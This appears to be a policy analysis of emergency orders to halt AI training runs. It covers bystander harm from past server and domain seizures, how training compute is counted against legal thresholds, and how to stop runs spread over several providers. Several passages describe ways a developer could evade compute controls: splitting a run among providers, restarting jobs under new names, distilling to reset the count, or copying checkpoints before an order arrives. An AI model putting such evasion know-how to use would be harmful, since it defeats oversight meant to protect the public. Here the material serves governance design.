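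An enclosure is a metal case that holds a row of thin computers. *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011), by Pinboard, a bookmarking site that lost its main server, compares the computers to books on a shelf. DigitalOne first said that agents had taken three enclosures. A few days later it told the founder of Instapaper, another customer, that they had taken only one, which held 16 servers, according to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011).

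DigitalOne's chief executive said the websites of 120 other companies were still down 35 hours after the FBI raided the web hosting firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011). Most of DigitalOne's customers were hosting companies with customers of their own, so one server could support many businesses. DigitalOne also had trouble restarting its remaining equipment. These figures come from the company, and the FBI did not comment at the time.

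DigitalOne had no staff in the building and assumed the fault was technical until it learned of the raid, three hours after the raid began. An order for a single server should give the server's slot number and the enclosure's serial number, and someone who knows the equipment should be there to point out the server.

Seizing only one server can still affect bystanders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes an FBI investigation of bomb threats emailed to the University of Pittsburgh. The FBI seized a server that had relayed the threats and that an Italian activist group also used. EFF says the seizure disrupted legitimate traffic and gained the FBI nothing. The FBI later returned the server.

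### Domain names with thousands of users

A domain name such as mooo.com can have many subdomains, like "alice.mooo.com", and each can belong to a different person. In February 2011, U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement set out to close 10 websites that carried images of child abuse. It obtained a warrant and had the domain registries, which keep the master lists of names, redirect the sites to a warning page. The redirected names included mooo.com, which the company FreeDNS let the public share.

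About 84,000 subdomains then led to the warning page, according to TorrentFreak. Most were personal or small-business sites. *ICE Confirms Inadvertent Web Site Seizures* (Claburn, 2011) quotes ICE's admission that it had "inadvertently seized" a "higher level domain name". ICE did not confirm the number of sites.

The warning page listed the penalties for child pornography, so it falsely implied that thousands of people had committed a serious crime. FreeDNS got mooo.com back after two days, but the warning stayed on some sites for up to five days because computers across the internet store copies of where each name leads, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *Department of Homeland Security Mistakenly Shuts Down 84,000 Web Sites* (2011). If a suspension order requires a public notice, it should not accuse anyone whose service is down.

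Microsoft caused a much larger outage in 2014, though its plan was more careful. It was trying to stop malware that Krebs on Security (2014) linked to more than 7.4 million infections of Windows computers. The criminals behind it used No-IP, which gives a computer a fixed name even when its internet address changes. On 30 June, under an order from a federal judge in Nevada, Microsoft took control of 23 of No-IP's domains. It intended to block the criminals' subdomains and pass all other traffic through.

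The traffic did not get through because Microsoft had misconfigured its servers, which then failed to answer the usual billions of queries a day, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014). Nearly 5 million names stopped working, and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. EFF counted just over 18,000 subdomains that the criminals were using and calculated the seizure was 99.6% overbroad. No-IP says Microsoft had cited 22,000 names, which gives almost the same percentage.

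ICE had specified the wrong target. Microsoft could tell the criminals' hostnames from the others, but it had not made sure that its servers could handle everyone else's traffic. A suspension order carries the same risk if it requires a provider to filter or reroute other customers' work instead of leaving it alone. It is also unwise to rely on whoever carried out the suspension to confirm that other customers' service has been restored. Microsoft reported on the morning of 1 July that all the domains were fully working, which No-IP says was false.

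Microsoft had asked the court to act in secret because the criminals might otherwise move to another service. EFF replied that this was a reason to keep the plan from the criminals, but not from No-IP, which could have corrected Microsoft's mistakes. No-IP says that it would have removed the abusive names after a quick call or email, and that it had already banned many of them. Microsoft later accepted that No-IP's owner had not been knowingly involved. EFF has the better argument, and it applies to cloud providers too. Unless officials suspect the provider, they should consult it in confidence before they act.

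### Blocking by internet address

If an AI system is attacking other computers, an official may know only the internet address the attack comes from, which other customers may also be using. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined addresses on five security block lists and found that almost half hosted only one domain. It concluded that the lists cause minimal collateral damage. That is less reassuring for an order about a single address, because slightly more than half of the addresses hosted at least two domains, and one domain can serve a very large number of people.

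Blocking a provider's whole network is far more harmful. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) studied Snowflake, which helps people get around censorship by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers. It measured how many of these volunteers a censor could block, and how many ordinary websites the censor would block along with them.

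| Networks the censor blocks | Volunteers' computers blocked | Ordinary websites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access providers, such as those serving homes | More than 80% | Less than 10% |
| Hosting companies | Less than 15% | More than 80% |

Rented AI computing runs on hosting networks, where blocking does the most damage to websites. The study did not count other losses, but it notes that blocking home networks would also disrupt services that connect people's computers directly.

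Efforts to stop illegal football streams have also disrupted unrelated services. Italy's Piracy Shield system requires internet providers to block a reported address or domain within 30 minutes, which leaves little time to find out who else uses it. In October 2024, providers blocked a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads. In Spain, the football league LaLiga obtained court permission for blocks that have hit addresses Cloudflare uses to deliver many unrelated websites.

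In a cloud data centre, a network address often belongs to a gateway that passes traffic to many customers' machines. An official should therefore give the provider the address and the exact time of the attack, and ask which customer was responsible. The order can then name that customer's job.

### What happened to Megaupload's users

Bystanders can also lose their files when a government freezes a company's money. In January 2012 US prosecutors charged the file-storage company Megaupload with several federal crimes, and a court froze some of its funds. Agents then searched servers that Megaupload rented from Carpathia Hosting. According to the US government's *Response of the United States to Non-Party Kyle Goodwin's Motion* (2012), the search took about a week, and agents copied some of the data but kept none of the servers. Megaupload estimated that copying all 1,103 servers would have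 taken about 22,000 hours of work, or roughly 20 hours per server.

Users lost access without agents having to take the servers. The filing acknowledges that the freeze on Megaupload's assets had apparently ended its service. Carpathia still had about 28 petabytes of storage full of other people's files, on machines that Megaupload no longer rented.

According to EFF, Kyle Goodwin had used Megaupload to store and share videos of high-school sports in Ohio, which he filmed for a business called OhioSportsNet. EFF helped him ask the court for his files. Carpathia also asked for a court-approved way for customers to retrieve files before deletion, EFF reported.

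The government said it did not oppose giving Goodwin access, but that he should pay for it himself. It gave several reasons:

- It had neither seized nor copied his videos, so it had nothing to return.
- An order to pay for recovering the videos would amount to damages, which the rule on returning property does not allow.
- Goodwin had lost business, which money could make good, and if Megaupload or Carpathia had broken a contract with him, he could sue them.
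- If he won, anyone whose business suffered because of a search of someone else could make a similar claim.

The last point has some force, since a search can disrupt many contracts. The suggestion that Goodwin sue is weaker. A claim against Megaupload might have produced nothing for years because the government had frozen its funds, and Carpathia may have owed him nothing.

The judge held a hearing in April 2012 and told the parties to work out a solution themselves. TorrentFreak's *Megaupload User Asks Court to Order Return of His Data* (2012) reported that they had made no progress a month later. In October, nine months after the search, EFF reported that Goodwin still had no access and that the court was asking how a hearing about his data might proceed.

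Liquid Motors did no better in court when it sued on the day of the Core IP raid. The judge refused to order the return of its data, although the FBI offered to copy the data onto blank tapes. Pinboard got its server back in about a day. Microsoft agreed to return No-IP's domains before any court ordered it to, and No-IP had them all back by 3 July. No-IP's account of the settlement does not mention any payment to the users who had lost service.

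In these cases, bystanders got more help from whoever had cut them off than from judges. A co-tenant cut off by a suspension order could have an even weaker claim than Liquid Motors, because the government would not be holding the co-tenant's equipment. The co-tenant's contract may also excuse the provider for obeying the government. The order, or the law behind it, should therefore specify what happens to co-tenants.

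### Which protections work when there are only minutes

Suppose Provider X's cluster X-East-2 has 12,600 chips. Company A uses 12,000 of them for a training run and 40 for a hospital's patient-records service, and 14 other customers use the remaining 560. If officials can't identify the dangerous job and must stop the whole cluster, the hospital and the 14 other customers lose service.

If Provider X already knows which job to end, choosing the narrowest effective stop causes no delay. Otherwise, the broad stop has to come first. The order can still protect other customers by making their part of the stop expire automatically, so that they don't stay offline because an official forgot to lift it.

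A duty to report co-tenants before acting would have helped at DigitalOne. Provider X could probably list its own customers within minutes if its records are current. It could not quickly list its customers' customers, so officials should assume that a stop will affect more people than those listed. During an attack, Provider X should disconnect the cluster immediately and send the list afterwards.

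Exemptions for essential services can work just as quickly, but only if someone has identified those services in advance. They can also let a company hide work that the order is meant to stop. If an order exempts "medical work", Company A could label its training run as medical research. This is much harder if the order exempts only the five machines that run the hospital's service and bars new jobs on them. If an attacker may have taken over those machines as well, they have to be suspended too, and the hospital will need a backup.

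Providers don't know about some essential uses of their services. In a comment on No-IP's account of the outage, one customer wrote that he relied on the service for the cameras he used to check on his infirm mother, who lived alone. No official list of essential services would have included him. A phone line for co-tenants would let such people ask for an exception, though only after they had lost service.

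Of the possible protections, time to migrate is the least suited to an emergency. Moving 10 terabytes of hospital records takes over two hours on a 10-gigabit-per-second connection running at full speed, and the hospital would also have to find machines to run the service. Even at ten times that speed, moving 28 petabytes, the amount Megaupload rented, would take about 26 days. Pinboard kept its bookmarks because it already had a full copy on a second server, and it ran with fewer features for about four days. Lawmakers could require essential services to keep a working copy with another provider, which would cost money every year but would also help in ordinary outages.

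Returning data can wait until after the stop, as long as nobody deletes anything in the meantime. Someone has to pay for the storage, and it is best to decide who before the target runs out of money.

Compensation can wait too, so an emergency is no reason to refuse it. Deciding which losses to cover is harder. If chips rent for $3 an hour, refunding the rent on all 600 chips for a two-day stop would cost $86,400. Only $5,760 of that is for the hospital's 40 chips, and it would go to Company A, which rents them. The hospital might have cancelled operations at far greater cost. Full compensation would be fairer to the hospital, but officials who expect a huge bill may hesitate to act. As a compromise, lawmakers could cover proven losses up to a limit, with a higher limit for essential services. An official usually can't promise compensation that no law provides for. The UK amendment NC12 would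 have let the High Court order it.

The order for X-East-2 could include these paragraphs:

> 5. Within 10 minutes of disconnecting the racks, send the duty officer a list of the other customers affected, even if it is incomplete.
> 6. Leave the five machines listed below connected and running, but start no new jobs on them. If you see signs that an attacker controls them, disconnect them and call the duty officer.
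> 7. Two hours after the stop, restore every customer except Company A, unless the duty officer has told you in writing which customer must stay offline and why.
> 8. Do not delete any customer's files until 60 days after this order ends, even if the customer has stopped paying. The Department will pay for the storage.
> 9. Within 24 hours, give every customer except Company A a way to copy its own files.

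Paragraph 7 works only if the engineers can restore service to the other customers without restarting the attack. If they still can't find the dangerous job after two hours, the duty officer has to name every customer whose work might be responsible. That could mean all 14, but each would at least receive a reason it could challenge.

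## Naming a training run by the compute it uses

The orders drafted so far name a job, an account or a set of racks that officials have already found. A government that wants to stop all very large training may not know who is doing it. It can instead choose a compute threshold and order every developer to stop any training run above it. Each developer must then calculate how much compute its own run has used, and two engineers can get different answers for the same run even if both are honest.

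### How to count training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways to estimate the total. One uses the hardware:

chips × seconds × each chip's maximum speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their maximum speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% in practice, partly because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

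The other uses the size of the model and of its training data:

6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the software does roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and their developers should count only the ones used.

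Suppose each of Company A's 24,000 chips achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum on 16-bit numbers. The run then uses 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP a day. It passes 10²⁶ FLOP on day 121 and reaches 1.08 × 10²⁶ by the end of day 130.

If Company A's one-trillion-parameter model is dense, the other formula implies that it has processed about 18 trillion tokens by then. An official with both sets of records can check one against the other. If the training logs showed only 9 trillion tokens, Company A would have to explain how it used the chips for the other half of the time.

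The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. With that margin, Company A could honestly report passing 10²⁶ as early as day 85 or as late as day 157.

### Who has the figures

Company A can use both formulas because its training software records the speed and the number of tokens. A provider knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, but it usually has to guess the utilisation. It also sees only its own part of the run.

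| | Chips | FLOP by the end of day 130 | Passes 10²⁵ on | Passes 10²⁶ on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider X | 12,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | Day 25 | Day 242 |
| Provider Y | 8,000 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Day 37 | Day 362 |
| Provider Z | 4,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Day 73 | Day 724 |
| Whole run | 24,000 | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Day 13 | Day 121 |

On day 130, no provider sees a run above 10²⁶. If a government had ordered each provider to stop any job above that threshold, all three could obey and the run would continue. If the threshold were 10²⁵, all three would eventually notice, but Provider Z would notice 60 days after the whole run had crossed it.

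A wrong guess about utilisation can also mislead a provider. If Provider X assumed that its H100s always ran at full speed, it would calculate 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by day 130 and conclude that its own part of the run had exceeded the threshold.

A threshold order should therefore go to the developer, which can add up the compute used in the whole run. If officials don't trust the developer, they will have to combine the records of several providers.

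### Thresholds in law

Existing laws use compute thresholds to determine which developers must test their models or report on them. Crossing any of the thresholds below does not automatically stop a training run.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties to assess and reduce risks | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Safety frameworks and incident reports | In force |
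| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the US government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export entry 4E091 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A licence to export the weights | Rescinded in 2025 |

The current text of the AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities". The developer, which the Act calls a "provider", can try to rebut this presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance.

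California's law also applies once training starts, because it covers a company that has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with revenue of more than $500 million a year, as the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. A revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but it would be a mistake in a suspension order, because a new company with rich investors and no revenue can train a dangerous model.

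BIS created export entry 4E091 in January 2025 for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it was rescinding the rule. The entry restricted where weights could be sent and would not have stopped anyone from training. A sharp threshold can also be arbitrary. Under this entry, Company A could have sent its day-120 checkpoint abroad without a licence, but not the nearly identical one from day 121.

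### A proposed ban on large training runs

A threshold would work more like a suspension order under the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction. Their treaty would begin with the United States and China, and it has three bands:

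- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without approval.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and would have to show officials its code and data.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be banned, apart from exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Further training of existing models would be banned above 10²³ FLOP. Company A's run would cross the monitoring threshold after 17 minutes and the absolute limit after 29 hours.

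Scher and colleagues set these limits low to leave a safety margin, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs and because training methods keep improving. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would have been illegal under them.

The treaty would also limit hardware, to prevent anyone from evading the training limits by using many small sites. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", so Company A's chips at all three providers would count as one cluster.

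If monitoring revealed worrying abilities, the treaty's technical body could pause a single run or a class of runs. In an urgent case, its director could also change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the member governments on its council approved it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for the treaty, but officials writing an emergency order could copy this arrangement without adopting the rest of it.

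### What counts as one run

The order should count compute by model rather than by job. Otherwise, a developer could keep any run below the threshold by repeatedly stopping it and resuming it under a new job number. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. It also counts some compute used outside that run.

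| Computing | Does it count towards the EU's 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| The main run, including training resumed from a checkpoint | Yes |
| The developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including any the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
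| Failed experiments, and research that only teaches the staff something | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Training a larger model that the developer then distils into this one | No |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Suppose Company A's previous model used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate private training data for the new one. Under the EU's method, the new model would pass 10²⁶ FLOP on day 107 instead of day 121. If Company A put the same data on a public website, the date would be day 121 again, although the model would be the same. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public data because developers can't always tell which public text a model wrote. An emergency order could instead count the compute used for any data that the developer generated itself, whether or not the data is public.

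The exclusion for distillation could matter more. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators account for compute savings of up to ten times when a developer builds on an existing model. Company A's large model would itself have crossed the threshold, so the exclusion wouldn't help the company avoid attention altogether. But if the company finished the large model before a halt began, it could distil that model into a new one whose compute count would start from zero.

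Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for a model's first long training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California counts this compute, along with that used for reinforcement learning and other "material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Executive Order 14110 didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it under that order only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found a clear gain in performance at about that level. For Company A's model on day 130, 15% is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold. An emergency order would do better to count all of a developer's own fine-tuning, since the developer has the records.

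Fine-tuning by customers needs a different rule. If the count included the compute used to train the original model, a customer who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a model already above 10²⁶ operations would exceed the limit. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a large model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. How an order should treat fine-tuned models depends on what the order is meant to stop.

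The draft treaty defines a "training run" broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definitions don't specify whether to add up the compute from successive runs. A developer could argue that five rounds of further training at 9 × 10²² FLOP each were all legal, although together they used more than four times the limit.

### Does compute still track danger?

Compute thresholds rely on the observation that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and on the assumption that more capable models are more dangerous. Both relationships are loose, and the first is weakening. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, but used around a fifth of the training compute.

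Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, a developer could match it a year from now with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the slow rate or 1.7 × 10²⁴ at the fast one. Company A's chips would take about 40 days in the first case and two days in the second.

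Developers can also get more out of a finished model by using more compute for each answer, for example by letting it reason for longer or having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might then match one trained with 10²⁶, at least on some tasks. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold and the one in Executive Order 14110 don't account for this. The extra compute would make such a model expensive to offer to millions of people, but an attacker with one valuable target might be willing to pay for it.

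Critics conclude that a fixed threshold is a poor basis for regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker calls such thresholds "shortsighted". When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks instead of its cost and the number of computations.

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the compute in advance. Waiting to test the finished model would leave a government with far more places to watch. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards.

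This is a good reason to use compute as a first filter before a run has produced a model to test, but a much weaker reason to rely on it once the model exists, because officials can then examine the model itself. Ansari similarly calls thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that can't govern what happens after training.

Even as a filter, a threshold has to fall over time. To keep covering the same abilities, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to drop to 10²⁵ after about two years at the slow rate of progress, or seven months at the fast one. Few legislatures could keep up with the faster schedule, so officials would need the power to lower the threshold themselves. Each reduction would also bring in more companies and more harmless work. Barnett expects control through compute to become infeasible if progress continues until one consumer chip can train a dangerous model. He and Scher et al. would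 therefore also restrict some AI research, which is a much greater intrusion than stopping machines.

### When to use a threshold

A threshold makes the most sense in a general halt, meaning a stop to all training that might produce a more capable model. Officials can't name every run, because they won't know about all of them and some won't have started, but a threshold covers those runs too. It also treats competitors alike, so a company that stops is less likely to fall behind a rival. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to carry out such a halt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar "Compute Pause Button" that would block training above a set amount of compute.

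A general order to developers might read:

> 1. From 00:00 UTC on 14 December 2026, do not start or continue training any model that generates text, speech, images or video if its total training compute has passed 10²⁵ FLOP or will pass it under your current plans.
> 2. Count all training of the model at every site and under every job name, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Also count the compute you used to generate training data for it.
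> 3. If you expect the total to be between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, stop and send the Department your figures. You may continue once it confirms in writing that the run is below the limit.
> 4. You may continue to run models you have finished training.

Without the words "under your current plans", Company A's run would be legal until day 13. Paragraph 3 allows for the 30% error, since a run estimated at 7.7 × 10²⁴ could be at 10²⁵. The list of outputs leaves out weather models but would cover a very large model that only transcribes speech, so the Department would need a way to grant exceptions.

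A compute threshold would be a bad way to target one known danger. Suppose that on day 60, tests of a checkpoint show that Company A's new model is unusually good at breaking into hospital computers. The run has used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an order against runs that have passed 10²⁶ would not stop it for two more months. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would stop it, along with every harmless run of that size in the country. The official already knows which run is dangerous and can name it in the order. A training threshold also would not have helped in June 2026, when the government was concerned about a way around the safeguards of a finished model.

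A limit on size can still support an order that names a job. The order to Provider X barred Company A from starting new jobs on more than 500 chips in total. At the same speed as before, 500 chips produce 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a day and would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁶. Provider X can enforce this limit by counting chips, without estimating utilisation. But 500 chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP of fine-tuning in about two months, enough to improve a checkpoint considerably, so the order also blocks access to the saved files.

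## Stopping a job spread across several providers

Company A rents its 24,000 chips from three providers, so an order to only one of them leaves part of its training run going. Who an official has to serve with an order depends on who controls the run and whether the other sites can continue without the one that stops.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training like Company A's, which one organisation coordinates, from decentralised training, in which many parties contribute machines without a central coordinator. People often confuse the two. At least one company can stop all of a distributed run, but a decentralised run may have no such company.

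### How distant sites train one model

Most multi-site training gives each site a complete copy of the model and a different share of the training data. In the traditional method, the sites combine their results after every step so the copies stay identical. This requires extremely fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over the internet would take 5,000 years.

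Low-communication training needs far less data transfer, mainly because the sites synchronise less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each round has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for a set number of steps, without waiting for the others.
3. Each site works out how much its weights have changed and shares the changes.
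4. The software averages the changes, applies the result to the shared model, and gives every site the new version.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 0.50, and three sites change it to 0.56, 0.54 and 0.52. The average change is 0.04, so the shared value becomes 0.54. (DiLoCo also takes earlier rounds into account, which this example leaves out.) If the first site had shut down during the round, the other two would have produced an average change of 0.03 and a shared value of 0.53. The model would have learned from less data in that round, but training would have continued.

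The original DiLoCo still made every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that removes this wait. A central program, the "syncer", holds the shared model and can update it with results from as few as one site. If a site drops out, the syncer continues without it until it returns, and the returning site can copy the current model from another site.

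*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports tests of training under simulated, constant chip failures. At the failure rate assumed for 1.2 million chips, a run divided into eight groups kept 88% of its computing capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could shrink to fewer chips. The models trained had at most 9 billion parameters, and the chip numbers were simulated. Training also continued in tests after whole groups of chips were lost, and those groups later rejoined. The software would presumably treat a site closed by a government order like any other failed site.

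A tightly synchronised run is easier to interrupt. Microsoft has built data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta that can work on a single job over dedicated fibre-optic cables. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the engineer Mark Russinovich explains that all the chips have to update the model at the same time, so one slow part leaves the rest idle. Closing one site would halt such a job, at least until engineers restarted it from a checkpoint on the remaining machines.

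Stopping only the syncer might not be enough to stop a Decoupled DiLoCo job. The sites never wait for the syncer, so each could keep training its own copy of the model after the syncer stopped, although the copies would diverge. An order to switch off racks of AI chips, like the one for X-East-2, could also miss the syncer, because it runs on ordinary processors.

### The largest runs so far

Leading developers already train across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. Lockwood's *multicluster training* describes a similar arrangement for Google's Gemini, in which each large group of chips holds one copy of the model and all the copies are kept synchronized.

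Smaller organisations have published more detail. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained over the internet by participants who could join and leave freely. It compares that model with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model from the company Prime Intellect, which chose its participants. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a larger model that the company Macrocosmos began training in 2026.

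| Run | Size | Sites | Synchronisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Not public | Several data centres, at distances OpenAI has not published | Not public |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 computers with 112 chips, on several continents | After about 38 minutes of training, taking about 8 minutes |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 participants counted in each round, with at least 8 chips each | After 20 minutes of training, taking about 70 seconds |
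| Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion parameters | Four regions of the United States | In the background, while training continued |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion parameters, 1.1 billion tokens | 48 chips in five US data centres | After about 100 minutes of training, taking about 22 minutes |

Orion-100B was a demonstration that Macrocosmos stopped after about two days to save money. By then it had processed a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports another demonstration, which used a 176-billion-parameter model on four computers connected over the internet.

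For Orion-100B, Macrocosmos split the model into 16 parts and gave each part to three machines, so no machine held the whole model. If an order had shut down all three machines holding the same part, the run would have had to stop until other machines could take over that part.

Training runs over the open internet remain far smaller than those of the leading developers. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula based on parameters and tokens, which Company A's chips could do in 14 hours. It performs broadly like Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, on tests. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls it a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. For now, an emergency order against training is much more likely to concern a large developer, which officials can identify and serve with the order.

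### Whom to serve

The simplest choice is to serve the order on Company A, which coordinates the job. It can stop the job at all three providers, and its engineers know where every copy is. In June 2026 an order to Anthropic alone was enough to remove Fable 5 from three other companies' clouds. But this works only if Company A is willing and able to obey. Officials have to serve the providers as well if they don't trust Company A or if an attacker has taken control of the job.

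Suppose Company A's run has a separate copy of the model at each provider and 20 days of training left. The table does not account for small differences in efficiency.

| Who stops the run | Chips still training | Time needed for the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| Provider X | 12,000 | About 40 days |
| Providers X and Y | 4,000 | About 120 days |
| All three providers | None | The run can't finish unless Company A finds other machines |
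| Company A, at every site | None | The run can't finish while the order lasts |

Serving an order only on Provider X therefore halves the speed of the run and alerts Company A. The order drafted earlier also blocks access to the files at Provider X, but Providers Y and Z have their own copies of the model that are at least as recent as the last synchronisation.

If the run is tightly synchronised, stopping Provider X halts the whole run, but only until Company A restarts the job at the other two providers. An order to Provider X alone makes sense only if a delay is enough, or if officials are about to serve orders on the other two.

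The official also needs to find whoever holds the latest checkpoint. In a run with separate copies, every site has a recent version of the model. In a tightly synchronised run, the checkpoint might be held by a single provider, or by a storage company that has no AI chips and that nobody thought to include in the order. Ordering that storage company to withhold the checkpoint won't stop the training, but it can stop Company A from restarting from that copy.

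A job spread across distant sites may still involve only one company. Microsoft operates both the Wisconsin and the Atlanta sites, so one order to Microsoft could cover a job running at both. But two clusters in the same building could need two orders if different companies operate them.

### Finding every site

Officials can serve the order on every provider only if they know which providers are involved. Each provider sees only its own part of the job, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that providers' records don't cover machines a company owns.

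A developer could take advantage of this by dividing a run among providers so that no part of it attracts attention, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". Some bank customers split up large transactions in a similar way to avoid reporting rules. Company A may have used three providers only because none had 24,000 chips free, but its work is just as hard to see. On day 130 the whole run was above 10²⁶ FLOP, but no single provider's share was.

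Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that a determined, well-funded developer could use distributed training to get around existing compute thresholds, though at extra cost. He recommends several countermeasures:

- A register of AI chips, with a way for the chips to prove where they are.
- Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers, because a run at many sites needs many staff.
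- Registration of clusters according to their memory as well as their computing speed.
- Inspections at short notice, like those the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites.
- Investigation of large purchases of chips and other equipment.

Rewards for whistleblowers wouldn't require new hardware. Congress is considering a similar programme for violations of chip export rules, in a bill that the Senate passed in 2026. The location checks would take longer to introduce because, as Rahman notes, many chips already in use can't support them. These measures wouldn't help much with an order due to take effect in an hour unless they were already working.

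Rahman considers it ineffective to search internet traffic for signs of training. But Kryś and colleagues think a divided run might be detectable from the amount of data its parts exchange and the addresses they contact, though this would be difficult unless providers share information. Finding the rest of a run is easier once officials have found one part, because that part's provider can look up which outside addresses it has contacted.

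A duty to share information could be fairly narrow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would track each customer's use of chips and set warnings at fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. If the warnings went to a government office, the office could add up each customer's use across providers. This would work only if the providers could tell that they were serving the same company.

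It would be better for providers to report to that office than to each other. They are competitors, and a direct exchange would reveal their customers' business. It would also increase the number of people who could accidentally warn Company A.

### Serving every provider at the same time

Suppose Provider X stops at 18:00 but the other two don't receive their orders until 19:00. Their 12,000 chips do about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP in that hour, less than 0.02% of what the run had done by day 130, so the extra training hardly matters. A greater risk is that Company A uses the hour to copy its checkpoint somewhere else. At 100 gigabits per second, an 8.5-terabyte checkpoint takes about 11 minutes to copy.

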